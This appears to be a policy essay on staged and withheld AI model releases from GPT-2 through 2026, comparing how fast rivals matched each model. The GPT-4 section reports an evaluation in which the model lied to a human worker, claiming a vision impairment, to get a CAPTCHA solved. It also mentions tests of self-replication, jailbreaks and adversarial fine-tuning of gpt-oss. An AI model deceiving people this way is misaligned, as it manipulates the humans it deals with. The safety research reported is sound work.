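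*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to study the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

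### Others trained models of the same size

Other groups trained models as large as the full GPT-2 within three or four months. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, which generates and detects fake news. Its largest version, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture as GPT-2. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) put the cost at $25,000 for two weeks of training and $10,000 for collecting the data.

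Grover was trained only on news articles, so it was narrower than GPT-2 but better suited to the first abuse on OpenAI's list. When Zellers and colleagues had Grover rewrite human propaganda, the average trustworthiness score from paid raters rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The team at first gave Grover-Mega only to researchers who applied. On 17 September it let anyone download the model, saying on its code page, *Grover*, that other large language models were already public and that full release would do little harm.

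Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of personal spending and free use of Google's chips. In June Leahy promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers.

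The copy was much worse than the original, although it was the same size and was trained on similar hardware. Leahy's *Addendum* compares their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 18.7 and the copy 43.8, and on another GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109.5. Leahy suspected the copy wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, but still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

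When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on August 20, it wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Within eleven days, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released one. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, their write-up with colleagues, valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

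In September the software company Salesforce published a still larger model, with 1.63 billion parameters. *CTRL* (2019) describes it as the largest publicly released language model to date. Users can steer it with codes for subject, source and style. Solaiman and colleagues observe that this makes it easier to produce text that is convincing in a particular setting.

| Date in 2019 | Months since announcement | Model | Parameters | Who could download it |
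|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | GPT-2, smallest | 124 million | Anyone |
| May | About 3 | GPT-2, second size | 355 million | Anyone |
| May | About 3.5 | Grover-Mega, first presented | 1.5 billion | Approved researchers, from June |
| June | About 4 | Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | Nobody |
| 20 August | 6.1 | GPT-2, third size | 774 million | Anyone |
| Late August | 6.1 to 6.5 | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Anyone |
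| September | 6.5 to 7.5 | CTRL | 1.63 billion | Anyone |
| 17 September | 7.1 | Grover-Mega, full release | 1.5 billion | Anyone |
| 5 November | 8.7 | GPT-2, full size | 1.5 billion | Anyone |

OpenAI held the full model for 8.7 months, but the public had an equivalent after at most 6.5, so the hold delayed public access to a model of that capability by a little over six months. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and wrote that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

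These competitors were closely linked. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code that Grover's makers had published, and Grover's makers later cited other groups' public models when they released Grover-Mega in full. Developers on all four projects also thanked Google for computing power or for help with its chips. Leahy recalled that Google asked for no formal qualifications or rigorous application. If Google had asked what the developers planned to publish, it might have lengthened the delay with less effort than OpenAI could.

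OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model also prompted some of the work that ended the delay. Gokaslan and Cohen set out to copy the model because OpenAI had not released it, and Zellers and colleagues credit OpenAI's policy with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. More than five groups could have published a comparable model. Most did not, but the public got one once Gokaslan and Cohen, both students, decided that releasing it would do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues predict this pattern.

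The delay did not slow frontier development either. By August, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the model OpenAI was still withholding.

### What the partners found

While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it gave four research groups either the models or a way to sample from them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether people believe GPT-2's news stories. In their early tests, a person picked out the best samples. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious.

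The follow-up study removed the human editor. For each of the three larger versions, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people per version through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10.

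| GPT-2 version | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The smallest of the three versions scored significantly lower than the other two, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Of the full model's 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Many readers could not follow the logic of their story and some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might have produced it. The study used only one news topic. The researchers also surveyed readers of one version after another, so differences between the groups could explain a gap as small as 0.19 points.

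OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. This was reasonable because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and the full model seemed to add little, but a small gap does not show that either version was safe. If the ability that mattered was producing credible text, OpenAI had already made it public by releasing the 774-million version on 20 August, days before OpenGPT-2 appeared.

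In May OpenAI published a simple classifier that used word frequencies to tell GPT-2's output from human web text. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest. By November the company had fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, to detect the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. The test set contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, and a detector's flags are less reliable when machine text is rarer. If one in a hundred posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 written by people. About five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

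Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism tested what a determined user could do with GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They generated about 50 texts from each model and found that the vocabulary and topics mostly matched the source material, although the white supremacist model briefly argued against Christianity. Grover's detector, which had not seen such text before, missed most of it. But it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flags against one account would be grounds for suspicion. The sample was small, and matching the source material does not show that the texts would persuade readers.

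OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no working code or large-scale abuse. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with the model. The finding also applies mainly to the smaller versions, because full-size models had been public for barely two months.

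### Which findings needed the delay

Most of this research did not depend on keeping the model from the public. Kreps and McCain needed GPT-2's stories and the Middlebury group needed its weights, and both could have had them after an ordinary release. OpenAI could also have run its bias tests then, in which staff read at least 100 outputs for each prompt. Solaiman and colleagues describe work by Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the public 124-million-parameter version to write convincing fake product reviews and did not need the withheld versions.

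Staging let OpenAI see what people did with one version before it published the next. In August, it said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans. Neither did, so OpenAI never used the option to stop. The option still had value, because nobody knew in February how little misuse there would be.

Defenders also gained one head start. In May, OpenAI published text samples from all four model sizes, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. Anyone could then train a detector on the full model's output three months before OpenGPT-2 came out and six months before the full GPT-2 did. The better detector came out with the full model in November, so it gave defenders no lead.

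### The case against withholding

Many critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release" and argued for publishing the model. One critic, quoted in the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*, compared the model to Photoshop, which had not wrecked society because everyone knows that pictures can be faked. Another contributor to The Gradient replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that fakes had never been easier to make and people had never relied more on social media for the truth. The Photoshop comparison also gives some support to OpenAI's delay, because people would need time to become familiar with fake text if familiarity is what protects them.

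The record of misuse supports the critics on GPT-2 itself. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, was more guarded than most of the criticism. It argued for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it claimed no final answer and agreed that judging misuse takes expertise from outside AI.

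A second complaint was about who got access. Rowan Zellers, in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, pointed out that OpenAI had demonstrated its best version to journalists while initially giving researchers working on defences a much weaker one. The four partners later got more access, on strict terms. They had to report every four weeks, submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and wait for its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The terms limited OpenAI's legal liability but not the partners'. Gokaslan and Cohen, who were not partners, tried several times to ask GPT-2's makers about technical details, without success.

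A partner in that position may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it. Zellers faced the same difficulty as a developer choosing who would get Grover-Mega. He and his colleagues checked every applicant under rules they had made up themselves and gave the model to more than 30 teams, an arrangement he called far from ideal.

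Zellers' main objection was that secrecy weakens defence. In the Grover experiments, the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. On this view, withholding a generator also withholds the best detector of its output. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text the way GPT-2 does, outperformed one of the same size built on GPT-2.

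Zellers and colleagues' own data suggest that defenders mostly need samples. When their detector was trained on only a few dozen or a few hundred articles from the strongest generator, it did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a weaker version raised its accuracy to about 78%, and training on 5,000 articles from the strongest raised it to 92%. A developer can publish that many samples without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did in May. But researchers need the weights to fine-tune the model and study what it then produces, and the Middlebury work shows that an attacker would fine-tune it.

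### Did anyone copy the practice?

OpenAI responded to most of this by saying that the GPT-2 release was partly practice for future, more dangerous models. It argued that developers should learn to think before publishing while mistakes would still do little harm. In August it summed up its experience as "Coordination is difficult, but possible."

Several groups followed its example that year. Grover's makers published their smaller models first and restricted the largest. Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration in May but withheld the large model behind it. In August, AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Leahy's reversal was another example. Salesforce adopted the review but not the delay. It tried out a process based on work at the Partnership on AI, an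 industry and civil-society body, had outsiders help review the ethics of CTRL, and then published the whole model.

Most of this list comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in finding followers, but the groups' actions are public. They suggest that developers adopted review before release more readily than delay. AI21 limited its release to match what was already available, and Grover's makers stopped restricting their largest model once others had published theirs. That kind of restraint can hold back several developers, but only until one of them releases a model. In 2023, Solaiman found that staged release still had supporters but no standard length, while serious research on a model's social effects took weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI itself switched to an API for its next model, GPT-3.

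OpenAI also began the staged release without knowing how long it could last. Solaiman and colleagues write that before the announcement, the company was unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would build and publish similar systems. Even while it was withholding the model, it mostly could not find out how far replication efforts had progressed, because researchers customarily keep unpublished work private. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI organisations set up channels to tell one another about such work, since the effect of one developer's decision to publish depends on what the others are about to do.

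## Models held back between 2020 and 2025 and what rivals did meanwhile

After GPT-2, most leading developers stopped publishing the weights of their best language models and let people use them only through the company's own servers, if at all. Outsiders could no longer copy the weights, which made it harder to get around a delayed release, but rivals could still train their own models. The table compares ten well-known models that reached the public later than their developers could have released them. A rival counts as comparable if any member of the public could use it and it did roughly the same job about as well. This judgement is loose for image, video and voice models, because the field had no agreed test for them.

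| Model | Ready or first shown | Generally available | First comparable rival open to all | Documented safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, text) | May 2020 | November 2021 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | Training to follow instructions, content filter |
| LaMDA (Google, chat) | May 2021 | March 2023, by waiting list, as Bard | Character.AI, September 2022 | Training on human safety ratings |
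| Claude, first version (Anthropic, chat) | Spring or summer 2022 | From March 2023, at first on request | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Internal research, few details |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, text) | August 2022 | March 2023 | None until early 2024 | Tests by over 50 experts, training to refuse |
| LLaMA (Meta, weights) | February 2023 | March 2023, by leak | None before the leak | Vetting of applicants |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, images) | Spring 2022 | September 2022 | Midjourney, July 2022 | Content filters, changes to reduce bias |
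| Imagen (Google, images) | May 2022 | February 2024, as Imagen 2 | Midjourney, July 2022 | Some filtering of training data |
| Sora (OpenAI, video) | February 2024 | December 2024 | Dream Machine, June 2024 | Outside testing, watermarks |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, voices) | Late 2022, shown March 2024 | Still restricted in March 2025 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Consent rules for partners, watermarks |
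| gpt-oss (OpenAI, weights) | July 2025 | August 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Deliberately harmful fine-tuning |

### GPT-3 behind an API

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened an API to approved users the next month. OpenAI said it withheld the weights because selling access would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and an API would let it cut off anyone who misused the model. Staff also reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before it could go live. The commercial reasons alone would have justified an API, but they don't explain the waiting list that kept paying customers out, which may have been due to caution or a shortage of chips.

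OpenAI (2021) credited its progress on safeguards when it dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 API in November 2021. These safeguards included a free filter for harmful content, ways to monitor misuse, and the Instruct models, which followed instructions more reliably than the original GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the Instruct models partly on requests from early API users, so the period of restricted access supplied data the company needed to improve on GPT-3.

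By then OpenAI also had a competitor in AI21 Labs, which had restricted its own text generator in 2019. In August 2021, AI21 offered anyone immediate access to Jurassic-1, a model slightly larger than GPT-3. The public therefore waited about 14 months, instead of 18, for a model of this kind.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities, found that the first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, arrived 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and only approved researchers could download its weights. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had tried to copy GPT-3 earlier but never had enough chips. The study estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and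 that the total with experiments and failed attempts was about $49 million. Two students had copied GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of computing. That difference in cost is probably the main reason GPT-3 stayed closed for so much longer than GPT-2.

Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories under one parent company, did not need OpenAI's weights. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. According to a Rethink Priorities study, both laboratories already had the chips, data and engineers, and lacked only the knowledge that training on this scale would pay off, which OpenAI's paper gave them. The study estimates that, without publication, nobody else would have made the same discovery for another six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Because this is one researcher's judgement, informed by conversations with about 30 experts,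 the wide range matters more than the six-month figure.

OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by releasing the GPT-3 paper without its usual blog post, and for six weeks few people searched for the model. Interest jumped in July 2020, when early API users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Only a small group of approved users had access, but their posts made the model widely known. The study ranks publicity as the factor that did most to speed up similar projects.

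Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner than it did, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities judges that both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but does not estimate by how much. OpenAI's delay in publishing GPT-3 may have slowed the other leading laboratories more than the year and a half of restricted access that followed.

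### Two chatbots that waited, and ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a model trained for conversation, in May 2021, but limited public access to a few narrow demonstrations until 2023. Its researchers paid raters to label the model's replies as safe or unsafe, then trained the model to filter out the unsafe ones. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff a chatbot's mistakes would hurt the company more than they would hurt a start-up, because people trust Google's search results.

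A developer that keeps its model's weights secure can still lose the people who know how to build such models. Two of the engineers behind Google's LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left the company in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot service to the public in September 2022.

Anthropic also held back a chatbot in 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems was smaller. Perrigo's 2024 Time profile, *Inside Anthropic*, says training ended in the summer. Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and told Perrigo that the decision to hold Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

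OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. They launched it about two weeks later, using an older model. Some executives also wanted to launch it to get user feedback that would help improve GPT-4.

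OpenAI does not seem to have expected a race to follow ChatGPT's launch. According to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. The highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million in five days.

The rumours probably reduced the time gained by Anthropic's delay but did not eliminate it. If Anthropic could have launched Claude at the end of August 2022, and this would have started the same rush, then waiting postponed the rush by three months. Had OpenAI launched its chatbot in March 2023 instead, the rush would have been postponed by more than six months. In February 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted Amodei as saying that the world probably gained "a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

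Amodei's estimate fits the dates, but it comes from the person who made the decision. It also assumes that launching Claude would have had the same effect as launching ChatGPT. Anthropic employed roughly 50 people at the time and might have struggled to serve a million new users in a week.

Holding back a model can also show competitors that a company will give up money to be cautious. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on costly signals, meaning promises or actions that require a sacrifice from the sender. Helen Toner, then also on OpenAI's board, co-wrote the brief. It described the delay of Claude as a costly signal and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to provoke.

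However, Anthropic's delay could signal restraint only to rivals who knew about it, and Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly until March 2023. OpenAI seems to have heard in November 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot, but perhaps not that Anthropic was choosing to wait, and news of the chatbot alone sounds like a threat. The United States made a similar mistake in Armstrong and colleagues' missile example, when it hurried to match a capability that it could not inspect.

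Google and Anthropic both stopped waiting to release their chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023, Google opened Bard, which was based on LaMDA, to people on a waiting list, and Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses that applied. *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy, and quotes Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, calling the competition "a race to the bottom". Bostrom and colleagues would expect one developer's launch to end everyone's restraint, but commercial haste seems to have mattered more here than an over-optimistic estimate of the public benefit.

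### GPT-4's months of testing

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was holding back a much better model, GPT-4. It had been working on GPT-4 and its release plan since early August 2022. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching the model on 14 March 2023. One reason for the delay was the risk that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and speed up AI development. OpenAI also hired forecasters to predict how the timing of the launch would affect the race.

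More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security red-teamed GPT-4, which means they deliberately tried to make it misbehave in order to find and fix its weaknesses. An early version gave one expert the steps for making a dangerous chemical at home. OpenAI collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused.

OpenAI also used copies of GPT-4 to grade the model's answers against a written rubric that distinguished, for example, a clear refusal from an evasive one. Training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The second reward mattered because an early version had refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

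The launch version of GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests that OpenAI's rules disallowed. It followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a standard set of prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different models, so they do not show how much GPT-4 improved between August and March. OpenAI's pairs of early and late answers show that more directly, but the company chose them as illustrations. Users could still trick the launch version into breaking its rules, and OpenAI wrote that it would need to keep monitoring for abuse.

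OpenAI tested for more extreme dangers less thoroughly. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. In one exercise, the model got a worker on an online task service to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, after telling the worker it had a vision impairment. But the centre could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better in some relevant respects. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both, so this work was still incomplete after six months.

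Some users also got access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still holding it back. According to Neuron Makers, an online account of the period, Microsoft built the model into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 without naming it, five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Early users soon got hostile replies and declarations of love in long conversations, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Microsoft had adapted the model for its own use, so OpenAI's testers may never have seen the version that failed. Still, a fairly small group of ordinary users took only days to find a fault that months of preparation at the two companies had not removed.

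No rival caught up while OpenAI held GPT-4 back. Perrigo describes Claude 3, released in March 2024, as the most capable public system at the time by some measures, ahead of GPT-4. If so, rivals needed about 19 months from August 2022 to catch up, and the hold delayed public access to a model that capable by the full length of the hold. OpenAI lost little by waiting, partly because ChatGPT was already winning customers with an older model. But ChatGPT also set off much of the racing that the delay was supposed to discourage.

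### A leak within about a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, so the leak gave the public a model at least as capable as GPT-3 that needed much less hardware.

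Ten days later, researchers at Stanford University used distillation to make the smallest of the leaked LLaMA models imitate one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by the GPT-3.5 model and spent less than $100 on fine-tuning. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the imitation, called Alpaca, about as often as the original. OpenAI had kept its weights secure, but anyone with an API account could buy enough answers to copy much of the model's behaviour.

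Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use in July 2023. Meta's experience with the first version suggests that vetting recipients does little to contain a file once many people have it.

### Images, video and voices

OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, more gradually than any of its text models. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022, then added 1,000 people a week, and then opened a paid trial to more than a million. By September, when it removed the waiting list, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day.

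During those months OpenAI strengthened its filters against sexual and violent images and changed the system so that requests for, say, a firefighter produced people of more varied race and sex. It could try each change on a larger group than the one before, the use of staging that Stein-Perlman later described.

Rivals made image generators available to the public before OpenAI had finished its own release. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its generator to everyone in July. On 22 August Stability AI officially published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already leaked. Anyone with a good gaming computer could then make pictures at home and switch off the safety filter, while OpenAI's filters could improve only its own product. Stability AI's chief executive put the cost of training at about $600,000, around a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-3's final run. That low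 cost helps explain why rivals arrived so soon.

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 but released neither the code nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse and the pornographic and racist material in part of the training data. In February 2024, it added image generation to its chatbot using a successor, Imagen 2. Within weeks, Google suspended images of people because the system had produced historically absurd results, such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. The twenty-month delay had not prevented an embarrassing launch. In trying to fix an old fault, Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

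OpenAI showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. For a few months it was far ahead of anything the public could use. In June Luma AI opened its Dream Machine to everyone, and the Chinese company Kuaishou launched Kling in China. Runway offered its Gen-3 Alpha model to paying customers in July, and Kling became available worldwide later that month. OpenAI released Sora in December. The hold lasted ten months but delayed public access to this kind of video by about four. Showing Sora so early may have shortened that delay.

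OpenAI did some safety work during the delay. It tested a version without safeguards early in the year, and between September and December outside testers made more than 15,000 videos and pictures while looking for weaknesses. The released product added watermarks and limited the uploading of pictures of people. But in October Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company also needed to improve the model and find enough computing power to run it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the ten-month delay was due to each reason. In November, artists with early access objected to what they saw as unpaid promotional work and let the public use Sora for about three hours.

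OpenAI built Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. It announced the tool in March 2024 and gave it only to a few partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent. OpenAI had no lead to protect, because ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning to the public in January 2023. Within days of that release, users had faked the voices of celebrities. Holding back Voice Engine could only keep OpenAI's own tool from adding to the problem. OpenAI also used the announcement to urge banks to stop identifying customers by their voices, which would protect people against any company's cloning tool.

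### An open-weight model postponed

In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It moved the release from June to mid-July. On 11 July Altman postponed it again, saying the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it could not take the weights back once they were out. On the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that was especially good at programming. OpenAI released its models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the mid-July date.

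Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it as a well-equipped attacker might, to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology, with web browsing to help it, and at hacking exercises. The altered model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its API and had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI published this study with the weights, and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a section on outside safety experts' views of the method.

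This was a better test than anything OpenAI had done before the full release of GPT-2, because it measured how the model behaved after someone had tampered with it. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety training, and an ordinary test would not have measured the effect. The conclusion still depends on whether OpenAI set its risk threshold correctly and whether attackers would later find a better method of fine-tuning.

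The comparison with other open-weight models is weaker support for a release. It measures what one model adds to those already published, so each competitor's release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about the full GPT-2 in 2019. If every developer reasons this way, public access to dangerous abilities could grow a great deal through small steps, none of which looks serious on its own.

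If Kimi K2 counts as comparable, OpenAI's last postponement did not delay public access to a model of this kind, so its value has to come from the tests run in the meantime. If OpenAI had published the weights in July and run the same tests afterwards, it could not have acted on a bad result.

### Comparing the holds

Rivals took more than a year to give the public something comparable to GPT-3 and LaMDA, about four months for Sora, and no time for gpt-oss. Holds may have become less effective as competition grew, but the delays did not shrink steadily. Rivals matched DALL-E 2 in a few months but took a year and a half to match GPT-4, which dates from the same year.

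Cost and secrecy explain the difference better. A small company could afford to train an image generator, but GPT-4 needed a very large training run. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report for competitive and safety reasons. It had published many such details about GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities estimates that they saved EleutherAI about a month on a smaller model.

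These ten cases are a biased sample because they became known only when a company announced the model, someone leaked it, or a participant later talked about it. A model a company kept quiet and then abandoned would not appear in the table, and neither would one it released three months late without comment. The table may therefore omit the most successful holds, since rivals can't react to a model they don't know about. Companies also like to be known for caution, so they may describe a delay caused by an unfinished product or a chip shortage as a safety measure.

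The largest uncertainty is what rivals would have done without the delay. For Claude, this depends on how a launch by a little-known start-up in August 2022 would have affected Google and OpenAI, which the dates of later launches cannot show. Even for the GPT-3 paper, which many more people discussed and studied, estimates of the effect on rivals range from 1 to 18 months.

OpenAI did not make GPT-4's long testing period its normal practice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine some new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they are a poor substitute for experts looking for dangers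 that no test yet covers.

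## How many months rivals take to match a frontier model

Deciding when a rival had caught up with each of the ten models held back between 2020 and 2025 was partly a matter of opinion. Researchers can measure this more exactly for recent language models by giving many models the same tests and comparing the scores.

### How to compute a lag

A rival's lag is the time between its model's release and the earliest date on which any leading developer's public model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to open-weight models, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. No better open-weight model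 appeared in the following month, so the lag measured to 3 December, rather than to the release date, was 93 days.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines many tests into one scale. For each day in that period, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch resampled the test results at random many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

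### How the lag limits a hold

Holding back a model stops delaying public access once a rival offers everyone an equal one. The rival's lag, counted from the leader's release, is therefore roughly the longest delay one developer can add by waiting beyond its normal preparations. This limit is rough because the rival might have taken longer if it couldn't learn from the leader's launch, or might have held back its own model too.

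Researchers usually measure how long ago the frontier reached the level of a follower's new model. A developer considering a hold needs to know how long rivals will take to match its own model, which can be quite different. By Epoch's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the closed frontier when it came out in April 2026. It was also the first open-weight model to score higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old. An earlier Kimi model had fallen just short of GPT-5 in January. A hold can therefore last somewhat longer than the usual lag suggests if a rival's model falls just short of the held one, because matching it then has to wait for another release.

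### The leading developers are often weeks apart

The scores and release dates that Epoch published in May also show how quickly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic matched one another. This table covers only models that the public could use, so it leaves out Mythos Preview.

| Leading model | Released | Score | First of the other two to match it | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
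| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | None by 28 May | Over 84 |

The median of the five completed matches is 23 days. Epoch's uncertainty range for each of these models spans about ten points, more than any difference in the table, so some of the matches may be ties or near misses. Still, the dates fit Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone to hold back an ordinary frontier model would usually have had weeks before a competitor sold an equal one. GPT-4, however, had been on sale for about a year before a rival matched it.

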